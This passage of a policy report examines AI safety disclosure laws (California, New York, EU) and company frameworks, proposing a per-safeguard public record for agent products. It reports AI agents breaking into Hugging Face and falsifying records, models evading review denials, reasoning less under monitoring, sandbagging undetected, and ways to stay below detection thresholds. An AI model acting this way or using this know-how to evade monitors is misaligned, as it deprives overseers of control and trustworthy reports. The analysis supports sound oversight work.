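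Evaluators with better access still need to know what to verify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or disprove. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For example, an evaluator can try to reach a forbidden address from an agent's environment and record whether the connection fails, and a second evaluator can repeat the test, but no comparable test exists for the claim that a model's risk is "low".

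## What laws and standards require providers to publish

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, but a law can compel a company to disclose information. Some laws require disclosure only to an authority, not to the public. The European Union's main disclosure rules for large AI models have applied since August 2025, and California's since 1 January 2026. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 companies can register but don't yet have to comply.

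### California's public documents and private reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier developers", which are companies or people who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Stricter duties apply to large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

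A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the risk assessments and their results, and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. An agent that broke into the supplier's payment server would have to do extraordinary damage to reach this level.

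The law regulates the model and its developer. It doesn't mention an agent's tools, permissions or sandbox, or the monitoring of customers' work. A developer might describe these among its measures against catastrophic risk, but can choose how much to include. The builder of the shop's server-checking agent has no duties under the law because it didn't train the model.

The law covers internal use in more detail. The framework must explain how a large developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed the assessments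 from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

The public requirements mostly don't cover testing. A developer that gives a model to another firm mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it under the law, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report. This exception covers arrangements like Irregular's misconfigured tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

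Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that version to the state.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Breaking a promise in the developer's own framework counts as a violation, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer that promises "appropriate" controls during security tests has much more room to argue than one that promises to block all internet access, which would break its promise if a single test had access.

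The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An exaggerated claim about resistance to prompt injection would break this rule only if it concerned catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer law might apply.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and the company is not allowed to punish them for it. Such a report could expose a false account that outsiders could not check. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, so it may not help someone at an outside testing firm who notices that a sandbox has internet access.

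### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor had objected that the original bill's broad duties were not specific enough, and the amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

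The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions of catastrophic risk, critical incidents and permitted redactions. It has the same gaps on tools, permissions and isolation. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further publication requirements. The office could therefore ask for more information about agents without a new law, but it would have to tie the request to the existing law's purpose. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

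It is unclear whether the office can examine what it receives. It got its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The governor said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

The public will see a list of registered developers and, from 2028, an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. California's equivalent report begins in 2027. Customers will not be able to look up a particular product in either report.

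### More detail for Brussels, less for the public

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two states. Providers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act itself gives little detail on how to do this.

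The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories write a framework and a report on each model and give both to the AI Office, generally without redactions. They publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

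The Code also covers more of the issues that matter for agents. Risk assessments should consider a model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. Signatories must describe their safeguards and their limitations in the model report. Customers would most like to read this information, but they usually don't have access to it.

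Risk assessment under the Code starts during development, so it covers some internal testing. But the main duties concern models a company places on the EU market, and it is less clear how they apply to a prototype the company never intends to release.

Unlike the state laws, the Act also requires model providers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. The builder of the shop's agent should therefore receive information about the model's abilities and limits. The builder doesn't have to pass it on to the shop, and the supplier has no right to it. The Act regulates finished products too, but its heaviest duties apply to listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. Those duties probably wouldn't apply to an agent that checks a shop's web server.

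### When the reporting clock starts

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The last column below shows when a report would have been due if each set of rules had been in force and had covered that incident.

| Rules | When the clock starts | Deadline for the first report | Due date, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 4 August |
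| New York | A finding, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code | Awareness that the model was involved | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU Code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Providers send all of these reports to an authority.

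OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have made much difference. The delay came earlier, when staff misjudged the warning signs. New York's wording handles this kind of delay better than California's, because a company can't postpone the deadline by missing the obvious conclusion from facts it already has.

The state laws also may not cover the incident. A break-in that causes no physical injury and less than $1 billion in damage doesn't qualify on the basis of harm. It could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents had falsified records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue either way. The EU Code fits the incident better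 because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but it may not cover the unreleased prototype behind most of the agents.

Companies could also report to one state and not another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials compare incidents, but it wouldn't give customers more information.

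### How OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's new framework is fairly specific about dangerous abilities. It sorts cyber capability into three tiers, and a model can reach the top tier if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework is much more general about safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to each model and how it is released, but doesn't describe what an agent may do without approval.

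OpenAI's framework covers isolation in one sentence: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outbound network traffic] by default." The sentence appears among measures against insider threats, in a chapter mainly about protecting OpenAI's models and data from theft. It doesn't explain which environments have this protection or who can grant exceptions. The framework also mentions internal and external assessments of OpenAI's security controls, but gives no results.

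OpenAI published that sentence in late May, around the time one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The sentence may have accurately described the default setting, but Hugging Face could not tell from it whether the restriction worked.

The framework is equally general about incidents. OpenAI will notify authorities "within the required deadlines", but the framework doesn't list them. It is more useful on updates. OpenAI will revise a model's report if new integrations with its systems materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident, when this undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The condition about integrations is one of the few places where the framework covers the systems around a model.

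Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. In its summary, Anthropic listed the risks covered as cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and by July 2026 it had added harmful manipulation. The framework also describes capability tiers, the company's approach to safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response.

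For security work, Anthropic's compliance framework matters more than its better-known voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the framework covers cyber offence. Anthropic's transparency page lists the voluntary policy's current thresholds, which concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

According to the same page, Anthropic secures outside testing with multi-factor authentication and two-person controls, and avoids storing the content of those tests where possible. These measures protect the model and the tester's data, but not the owner of a server that a tested model attacks. Avoiding storage could also make an incident harder to find later, because investigators would have no transcript to search. Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July, the day it began searching its records for break-ins.

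### Voluntary guidance on agents

NIST's security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, already contains controls for least privilege, network boundaries and logging. US federal agencies must use it, but for most private companies it is voluntary. In 2025, NIST began drafting versions of these controls for AI systems, with separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with companies on testing and standards, ran the 2026 request for comments on agent security and started a standards initiative for agents in February.

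This work addresses the web-server problem more directly than any of the three laws, because it deals with what an agent can reach. But a builder could follow every recommended security control without publishing anything about them.

The guidance from Australia's ASD and allied cyber agencies is mainly for organisations that adopt agents. It can help the shop decide what to ask a vendor, such as whether staff can monitor and interrupt the agent, but the vendor has no duty to answer publicly.

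Governments and companies have also made broader promises. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken it.

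### Whether the law should require more detail

Voluntary disclosure has left large gaps, especially for business agents, and current laws do little to fill them. Requiring companies to answer the same list of questions would make products comparable and weaken the incentive to be vague, since companies could no longer choose which safeguards to describe. Anthropic supports California's law for a related reason, which is that it stops companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models improve or competition grows.

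Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. This works only if the disclosures contain the evidence lawmakers need, and frameworks about catastrophic risk won't show how often agents have unrestricted network access.

Cost is a serious objection to extending the duty to product builders, many of which are small. If a detailed report takes 40 hours of staff time and a builder updates its agent every two weeks, reporting on every update would take 1,040 hours a year, or about half of one person's working time. Requiring a new report only after an important change would reduce the burden, but someone would have to define which changes are important.

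Detailed rules can also become obsolete, and Anthropic wants flexible standards that don't lock in particular technical approaches. At least twice between June and November 2026, it changed which security requests its own Fable classifiers block, so a rule written around the June version would already be out of date. This is a stronger argument against prescribing a technology than against requiring providers to answer basic questions, because which addresses an agent can reach and who receives an alert will matter whatever technology comes next.

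Publishing the exact conditions that trigger a monitor could help an attacker avoid it, but disclosing that the customer must set up outbound network limits helps very little. The EU's method of sending details to a regulator reduces the danger, but it depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff to read them.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a vendor can truthfully say it has a sandbox even if nobody has checked whether the sandbox works. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the EU Code, offers model wording and sections for a company to fill in. This helps a company writing its first framework, but another company could copy the wording without changing its practices.

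Audits would make it riskier for companies to publish copied promises. An earlier draft of California's law required annual audits by outside firms from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. Auditors were scarce, and the delay until 2030 was meant to give the supply time to grow. Without the requirement, the state has to rely largely on companies' own accounts.

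Companies also worry about having to follow different rules in every state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law. Illinois has its own law, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In a later policy proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts rigorous federal rules, and then only on the specific subjects those rules cover.

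Requiring providers to publish a short set of facts about each agent product seems easier to justify than requiring longer reports on catastrophic risk. It would cost less, and the facts would reach the builders and customers whose settings determine whether an agent can contact the wrong server. None of the three sets of rules in the table requires this. The table shows New York's rules as they will stand on 1 January.

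| Information | Status | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk | Required | The public in both states; mainly the AI Office in the EU |
| Summary of a new model's risk assessments | Required | The public in both states; mainly the AI Office in the EU |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Required | State authorities; the AI Office where the Code applies |
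| The most serious incidents | Required | Authorities, with anonymous totals published by the states |
| A model's access to tools | Part of risk assessment under the EU Code; unaddressed by the states | The AI Office |
| A product's permissions, isolation and network limits | Recommended as controls; publication unaddressed | Whoever the vendor chooses |
| Monitoring and stop controls for customers' agents | Recommended as controls; publication unaddressed | Whoever the vendor chooses |
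| Network settings used in outside tests | Publication unaddressed | Whoever the developer chooses |
| Break-ins below the states' thresholds | Covered by the EU Code if serious; unaddressed by the states | The AI Office |
| Notice to the owner of an affected outside system | Unaddressed here, though other laws may require it | Depends on those laws |
| Which company supplies each safeguard | Publication unaddressed | Depends on the contract |

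## What a public account should say and what it may withhold

The company that built the shop's agent can publish which addresses the agent can reach even if no law requires it, and a customer can refuse to buy until the company does. Deciding how much to include is harder, because an account that covers everything becomes as long as a system card, and a very short one may leave out the setting that protects the supplier.

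### A recommended record for each safeguard

The list below is a recommendation, not an existing standard. For each safeguard, a provider or builder should publish ten facts:

- the harm that the safeguard addresses
- the system that enforces it
- whether it is on by default
- who can turn it off
- which products and test environments it covers
- how somebody tested it
- the result, with the number of attempts
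- its known failures
- what the customer must do
- the date of the last change

The list includes coverage because the product's safeguards weren't running during the Hugging Face break-in. One sentence about coverage is enough if it comes first, like the note on research settings that now opens OpenAI's account of training security.

A public account should give the total number of attempts or tasks behind each result. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's misbehaviour, it wrote that new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions in "a small set" of environments. That could mean an improvement from two catches in ten to five in ten, or from 40 in a hundred to 99. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI reported 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, so readers can work out the rate and its uncertainty.

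A result should also separate what an agent attempted from what it achieved. OpenAI makes this distinction in its guide for security chiefs, with the example of a coding agent that reads hidden instructions to install unapproved software. The agent may propose the harmful change, but the repository's rules keep it out of production. Similarly, if the shop's agent sends 20 requests to forbidden addresses and a firewall blocks them all, a claim of "no unauthorised access" would be true but would leave out that the model went out of scope 20 times.

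The record does not have to be long. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues used an average of 14 words for each entry they could fill in. At that length, ten entries for each of five safeguards would take about 700 words.

### The record for the web-server agent

Suppose the shop's agent comes from a small software builder, which runs it on its own computers. All the details in the next two tables are invented. The first covers the limits on what the agent can reach.

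| Invented example | Sandbox | Approved addresses | Read-only credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | The agent reads or damages other customers' files | The agent contacts somebody else's server | The agent changes the shop's web server |
| Enforced by | A virtual machine on the builder's computers | A network gateway outside the virtual machine | The web server, which checks each login |
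| On by default | Yes | No; the agent can reach any address until the shop enters a list | No; the shop has to create the login |
| Who can turn it off | Two of the builder's engineers, acting together | The shop's administrators | The shop's administrators, by issuing a broader login |
| Covers | Paid product, early-access version, release tests | Paid product and release tests, but not the early-access version | Any server where the shop has created the login |
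| Test | Scripted attempts to reach files outside the virtual machine | Requests to unlisted addresses from the shell, browser and package installer | Attempts to change settings on a copy of the server |
| Result | 0 of 400 succeeded | 2 of 500 got through; 0 of 500 after a repair | 0 of 200 succeeded |
| Known failures | Doesn't protect files inside the virtual machine | Can't tell a permitted check from an attack on a listed address | Doesn't limit requests that need no login |
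| Customer must | Keep customer records out of the agent's folder | Enter the list before first use and confirm who owns each address | Create a login that expires after a day |
| Last change | 3 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 October 2026 |

The second table covers the safeguards that depend on somebody noticing a problem.

| Invented example | Approval before any change | Monitoring and stop |
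|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | The agent makes a change nobody wanted | The agent keeps working after it leaves its scope |
| Enforced by | The harness, which releases a ten-minute login after approval | A monitor on the builder's computers that reads tool calls and results |
| On by default | Yes | Yes |
| Who can turn it off | Only the builder | Only the builder |
| Covers | Paid product, early-access version, release tests | Paid product and release tests, but not the early-access version |
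| Test | 300 proposed changes, many sent in parallel; one harmful request shown to each of 40 people | 100 planted out-of-scope sessions and 5,000 ordinary ones |
| Result | 0 of 300 ran before an answer; 9 of 40 people approved the harmful change | Caught 91 of 100; wrongly stopped 10 of 5,000; slowest stop took six minutes |
| Known failures | People approve harmful changes; reading needs no approval | Missed 9 of 100; can't recall a request already sent |
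| Customer must | Choose approvers who know the server | Name a contact who answers at any hour |
| Last change | 17 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 |

The most important entry for the supplier is the "No" under approved addresses. The builder could truthfully advertise "outbound network controls" while every new customer's agent could reach the whole internet. The coverage row also shows that if the shop tries the early-access version, its agent has no address limits and nobody monitors it.

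The shop's engineer can judge the results because the account gives the totals behind them. None of the 200 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The monitor caught 91 of 100 planted sessions, so its true detection rate for cases like these is probably between 84% and 95%. It wrongly stopped 0.2% of ordinary sessions. A shop that runs 50 sessions a day should expect about one wrongful stop every ten days, and can decide beforehand who will deal with it.

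Most people will never read two tables, so the builder should also publish a short version. The following text states the main facts for the general public in 150 words, with the same invented figures:

> This agent checks your web server for known security flaws. It works in a separate virtual machine on our computers. We ask you to list the addresses it may contact before you use it, because until then it can contact any server, and to give it a login that can read settings but not change them. A person you choose must approve every change. In our tests, no change ran unapproved, but 9 of 40 people approved a harmful one. We monitor the agent and try to stop it if it leaves your listed systems. We caught 91 of 100 test cases. The slowest stop took six minutes, and stopping can't take back a request already sent. The early-access version has no address limits or monitoring, so you should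 keep it away from real systems. We last changed these protections on 24 November 2026. If our agent contacts your server without permission, you can call our security team at any hour.

The last sentence is for the supplier, who has no account with the builder and no other way to find out whom to call. The short version leaves out the repaired gap and the wrongful stops, so it should link to the full record.

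### Three claims rewritten

Product pages often describe safeguards in phrases that no reader could disprove. In the table below, the first two rewritten claims use the invented record, and the third uses figures OpenAI published for Astra.

| Weak claim | Claim a reader could check |
|---|---|
| "Runs in a secure sandbox" | Each task runs in its own virtual machine. In 400 scripted attempts, nothing reached a file outside it. The agent can contact any internet address until the customer enters a list. |
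| "A human is in the loop" | The agent can't change a file, setting or program until a person the customer has chosen approves. Reading and scanning need no approval. In a test, 9 of 40 people approved a harmful change. |
| "Blocks cyber misuse" | In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a working demonstration of an exploit. With the Daybreak Blue access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, it completed 92%. |

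How secure a sandbox is also depends on the model trying to escape it. OpenAI tested two models on 22 challenges built around flaws in the kinds of software that sandboxes use, such as programs that read files or filter network traffic. OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone and surrounds it with containers and hardened virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one challenge and Astra solved ten. A test with only GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, would have made the software look much safer, so the builder should record which model carried out each test. The builder's 400 scripted attempts are weaker evidence than 400 attempts by a capable model, since a script only covers what its author thought of.

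A customer can check part of the first claim by asking the agent to contact a harmless address that the customer owns but has left off the list. If the page loads, the limit isn't working.

A human "in the loop" may not be paying attention. Feng and colleagues make this point about "watch mode", in which an agent works on a sensitive page, such as a bank's website, only under the user's direct supervision. They compare it to Tesla's driving software, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, though drivers may still stop concentrating. Readers need to know which actions require a person's approval and how often people catch a bad one.

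The third claim needs two figures because the safeguard treats two groups of users differently. Saying only that it "blocks cyber misuse" would mislead anyone who wants to know what a stolen or misused Daybreak account could do. OpenAI's percentages would be even more useful if the number of tasks were given with them.

### Whether secrecy makes a safeguard stronger

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply this principle to other systems because designs leak, and a safeguard that works only while nobody understands it can fail all at once. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find mistakes that its designers missed.

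The principle suits the address list well, because someone who knows that the gateway blocks every unlisted address still can't reach one unless the gateway has a flaw. It suits classifiers less well, because they make mistakes, and an attacker who knows what they detect can search for those mistakes more efficiently.

OpenAI's own testing supports this concern. Many of its internal testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, neither of which customers can see. OpenAI reports that this access made weaknesses easier to find, and the internal searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. Four outside firms, which could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and OpenAI used a great deal of computing power in its own search, but it's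 reasonable to conclude that the inside information helped.

A small amount of information can also weaken a badly designed monitor. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target while a monitor read only its written reasoning. When Astra didn't know it was being monitored, the monitor caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote less reasoning, and some successful attacks came with none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

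A provider can't be sure that a model won't learn or guess that it's being monitored, which is a good argument for improving the monitor instead of hiding its existence.

A provider can reasonably withhold its exact thresholds. Suppose it reviews an account after ten blocked requests in an hour. An attacker who knows the number can send nine an hour and make 1,000 blocked attempts in under five days without a review, while one who doesn't know it will probably trigger a review within the first hour. Publishing the number would help attackers a lot and honest customers hardly at all. For Astra, OpenAI sensibly explains that accounts which cross certain risk thresholds may face closer review, tighter restrictions or a ban, but it doesn't publish the thresholds.

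The provider should therefore keep such details private without relying on their secrecy. Testers should know the thresholds when they attack the system, and the provider should publish how well the safeguard withstood their attacks. In this example, adding a weekly limit on blocked requests would protect the provider better than hiding the hourly one.

### What to withhold and what to publish

The table below is also a recommendation. A public account should include an item if publishing it would help customers and affected outsiders more than it would help an attacker.

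| Information | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection thresholds and exact triggers | Withhold | Attackers could stay just below them |
| Attacks that worked | Withhold the method; publish the number | Anyone could copy the method |
| An unpatched flaw | Withhold the method until the repair; warn customers who can protect themselves | The delay protects people only while attackers don't know the flaw |
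| Customers' names, files and logs | Withhold | The information belongs to the customers and the people they serve |
| A safeguard's existence and coverage | Publish | Customers may otherwise count on protection they don't have |
| Default settings and the customer's tasks | Publish | Customers can't switch on a control they don't know about |
| Known limits, in general terms | Publish | Customers need to know where to add their own controls |
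| The kind of information left out, and why | Publish | Readers may otherwise take the account for a complete one |

Coverage is the hardest of these to publish, because disclosing a gap can help an attacker. OpenAI discloses that the system that monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of the interfaces other companies' software can use to access the model. For some requests through a newer interface, the system can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation.

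Publishing the gap was the right decision. A malicious user could choose one of these routes on purpose but would gain little, because this system mainly looks for agents that overstep, and OpenAI's separate misuse monitors scan all conversations. But if the shop's agent used one of these routes, the builder would have to add its own automatic stop or switch to an interface where OpenAI can pause the agent.

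Known limits can embarrass a developer as well as help attackers. OpenAI tested whether part of its monitoring system would notice when Astra deliberately did badly on coding tasks. When the testers told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor flagged only 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this. The figure is almost no help to an attacker trying to break into a system, but it should make a customer more cautious about a security scan that finds no flaws.

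### Summaries, delays and confidential review

A summary lets a company publish its conclusions without the details that would help an attacker. The safeguards section of Astra's card is a public summary of an internal report that OpenAI used in deciding to release the model. OpenAI says the internal version contains information that might be useful to attackers.

Summaries can also leave out exceptions. The overview at the start of Astra's card states that OpenAI monitors all customer work in which the model uses tools, but the gaps in coverage appear much further down. Someone who read only the overview would not learn that the system can't pause the agent in some cases. A summary should include any exception that would change what a customer does, even if this makes it longer.

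Delaying publication makes sense for information that is dangerous only temporarily. In supervised tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and built working exploits for both. The first browser exploit took 29 hours, and Astra needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI published these results but did not name the products or explain how the exploits worked, because some systems might remain unpatched. Readers learned how capable the model was, and the affected developers got time to repair the flaws.

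A company that delays disclosing a detail should state which event will end the delay, such as the release of a repair, and set a latest date in case the repair never comes. It should also consider whether customers could protect themselves in the meantime. Suppose the invented builder discovers on 10 November that two of its 500 test requests got past the address list, and repairs the gap a week later. It has good reason to withhold how the requests got through until the gap is repaired, but it should tell customers on 10 November that the list is unreliable, so that they can stop using the agent until then.

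Some evidence will remain too dangerous to publish. For biological risks, OpenAI keeps its detailed threat scenarios private but has shown them to selected outsiders to critique. A confidential review is more useful to the public if the reviewer can publish a conclusion, as METR did after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld. The published review should name the reviewers, describe what they saw and for how long, and say who could remove text from it. It should also say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

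Small builders may not be able to afford such a review, but they can still show a large customer their test records under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI advises companies to ask for an outside vendor's threat models and past security audits before connecting an agent to that vendor's services. This helps the shop, but the supplier still has to rely on what the builder publishes.

### Four documents for different readers

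No single document suits everyone who needs this information. A system card describes a model at release, a product help page explains how to set the product up, and an incident report reconstructs a failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

| Document | Question it answers best | Who needs it most | Main weakness |
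|---|---|---|---|
| System card | What did the provider test, and what happened? | Builders and outside critics | Can't describe each customer's settings |
| Product help page | What must I switch on, and how do I stop the agent? | The customer's engineers | Instructions aren't evidence that a control works |
| Incident report | What failed, who noticed and what changed? | Affected people and other companies at risk | Covers one case, often in the responsible company's words |
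| Safety case | Why should anyone accept this system for this use? | Regulators, boards and cautious buyers | Depends on assumptions that may be wrong |

The ten-part record belongs on the help page, because engineers look there before switching something on. Some of the settings it covers are easy to miss. For example, OpenAI can send alerts about possible misalignment to a company's own security team, but only after someone at the company configures them. The system card can give the full test results behind each entry.

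An incident report should begin with a short, plain account, so that a reader who stops there knows the main facts. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the Hugging Face break-in in two sentences, covering what the models did, whose systems they compromised and the fact that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for a test. Investigators and other AI companies also need the dates and the missed warnings.

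A safety case differs from the other documents because its author has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. Suppose the builder wants to show that the shop's agent won't contact anybody else's server. Its argument has three parts:

1. The list contains only servers that the shop owns.
2. All of the agent's traffic goes through the gateway.
3. The gateway blocks every address that isn't on the list.

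The builder can support the third part with its clean repeat test. The second is harder, because the test covered the shell, browser and package installer but perhaps not every other route. The first depends entirely on the shop. If a reviewer were 95% confident in the first part, 98% in the second and 99% in the third (invented figures), and if the parts were independent, the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument would be

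0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

The largest doubt is about the shop's own list, so more testing of the gateway would do little to reduce it. A reader could find nothing wrong with the builder's system card or the shop's inventory and still miss this doubt, because neither document connects the list to the conclusion about the supplier.

Support for safety cases has grown among researchers and companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, though questions about the method remain open. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement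 learning training run continues.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This seriously limits arguments that depend on how a model will behave. The web-server case depends much less on that, since its three parts concern a list, a network and a gateway, so it would be sensible to start with narrow cases about what an agent can reach.

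### Keeping the account up to date

A correct account can become wrong when the product changes or somebody finds a mistake in a test. The card for Astra, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, begins with a log of later changes. By the end of the month, the log had six entries.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained the limits of the alignment tests more fully; revised a section on how the model reasons about being graded, and removed a chart from it |
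| 22 September | Corrected health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration; added two smaller models; noted that some alignment tests had changed |
| 29 September | Added the always-on agents called dots |

OpenAI was right to date each change in the log, give a reason for the corrected scores and repeat the notice beside the affected results. Someone who had read the card on 3 September could find the new material without comparing two long documents.

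GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denial from automatic review in 5% of runs of the original test and 7.3% of runs of the updated version. Without the notice that the test had changed, a reader might think that Sol had become worse.

But the log doesn't give the old health scores, so a reader can't see how large the error was without a saved copy of the earlier card. In one of the changes on 9 September, OpenAI added a warning that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. That warning should have been in the original card, because people who read the card during its first six days, when public interest was probably highest, didn't see it.

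A good log should therefore include the old value, the new value, the reason and anything customers need to do. For the invented builder, one entry might read: "17 November 2026: 2 of 500 test requests got past the address list. We fixed the gap, and a repeat test blocked all 500. If you used the agent before this date, check its network log for addresses you don't recognise." The builder should also keep earlier versions online so customers can see what it promised on the day of an incident.

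The date of the last change is useful even when nothing has gone wrong. If the builder replaces the model in its agent on 1 December and the sandbox entry still lists a test from 3 November, the shop can see that nobody has tested the sandbox with the new model.

### Whether readers understand these documents

There seems to be little direct evidence on what a public account should say or may withhold. Researchers have checked what companies disclose, but those checks don't show what a customer understands after reading the disclosures.

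When Staufer and colleagues checked each other's entries in the AI Agent Index, they had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 (2.7%). This suggests that people with relevant expertise and detailed instructions can mostly agree on what a company has disclosed, although agreement is easier when the second reader is checking an existing answer, as was the case here. An engineer at the shop would have neither the instructions nor a colleague to catch mistakes.

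The Astra card suggests that specialists can struggle too. OpenAI removed the chart on 9 September "to reduce confusion" and added examples to explain the difference between two of its terms. OpenAI doesn't say who was confused, but the card had been public for less than a week.

Feng and colleagues observe that too little information about an agent's actions prevents oversight, while too much can overwhelm users. They want products to show whether a sandbox is still intact, for example by displaying its age and any sign of a leak, but warn that a poor measure could convince users that a broken sandbox is intact. They advise regulators to test such displays on real users, in case a rule has the opposite of its intended effect.

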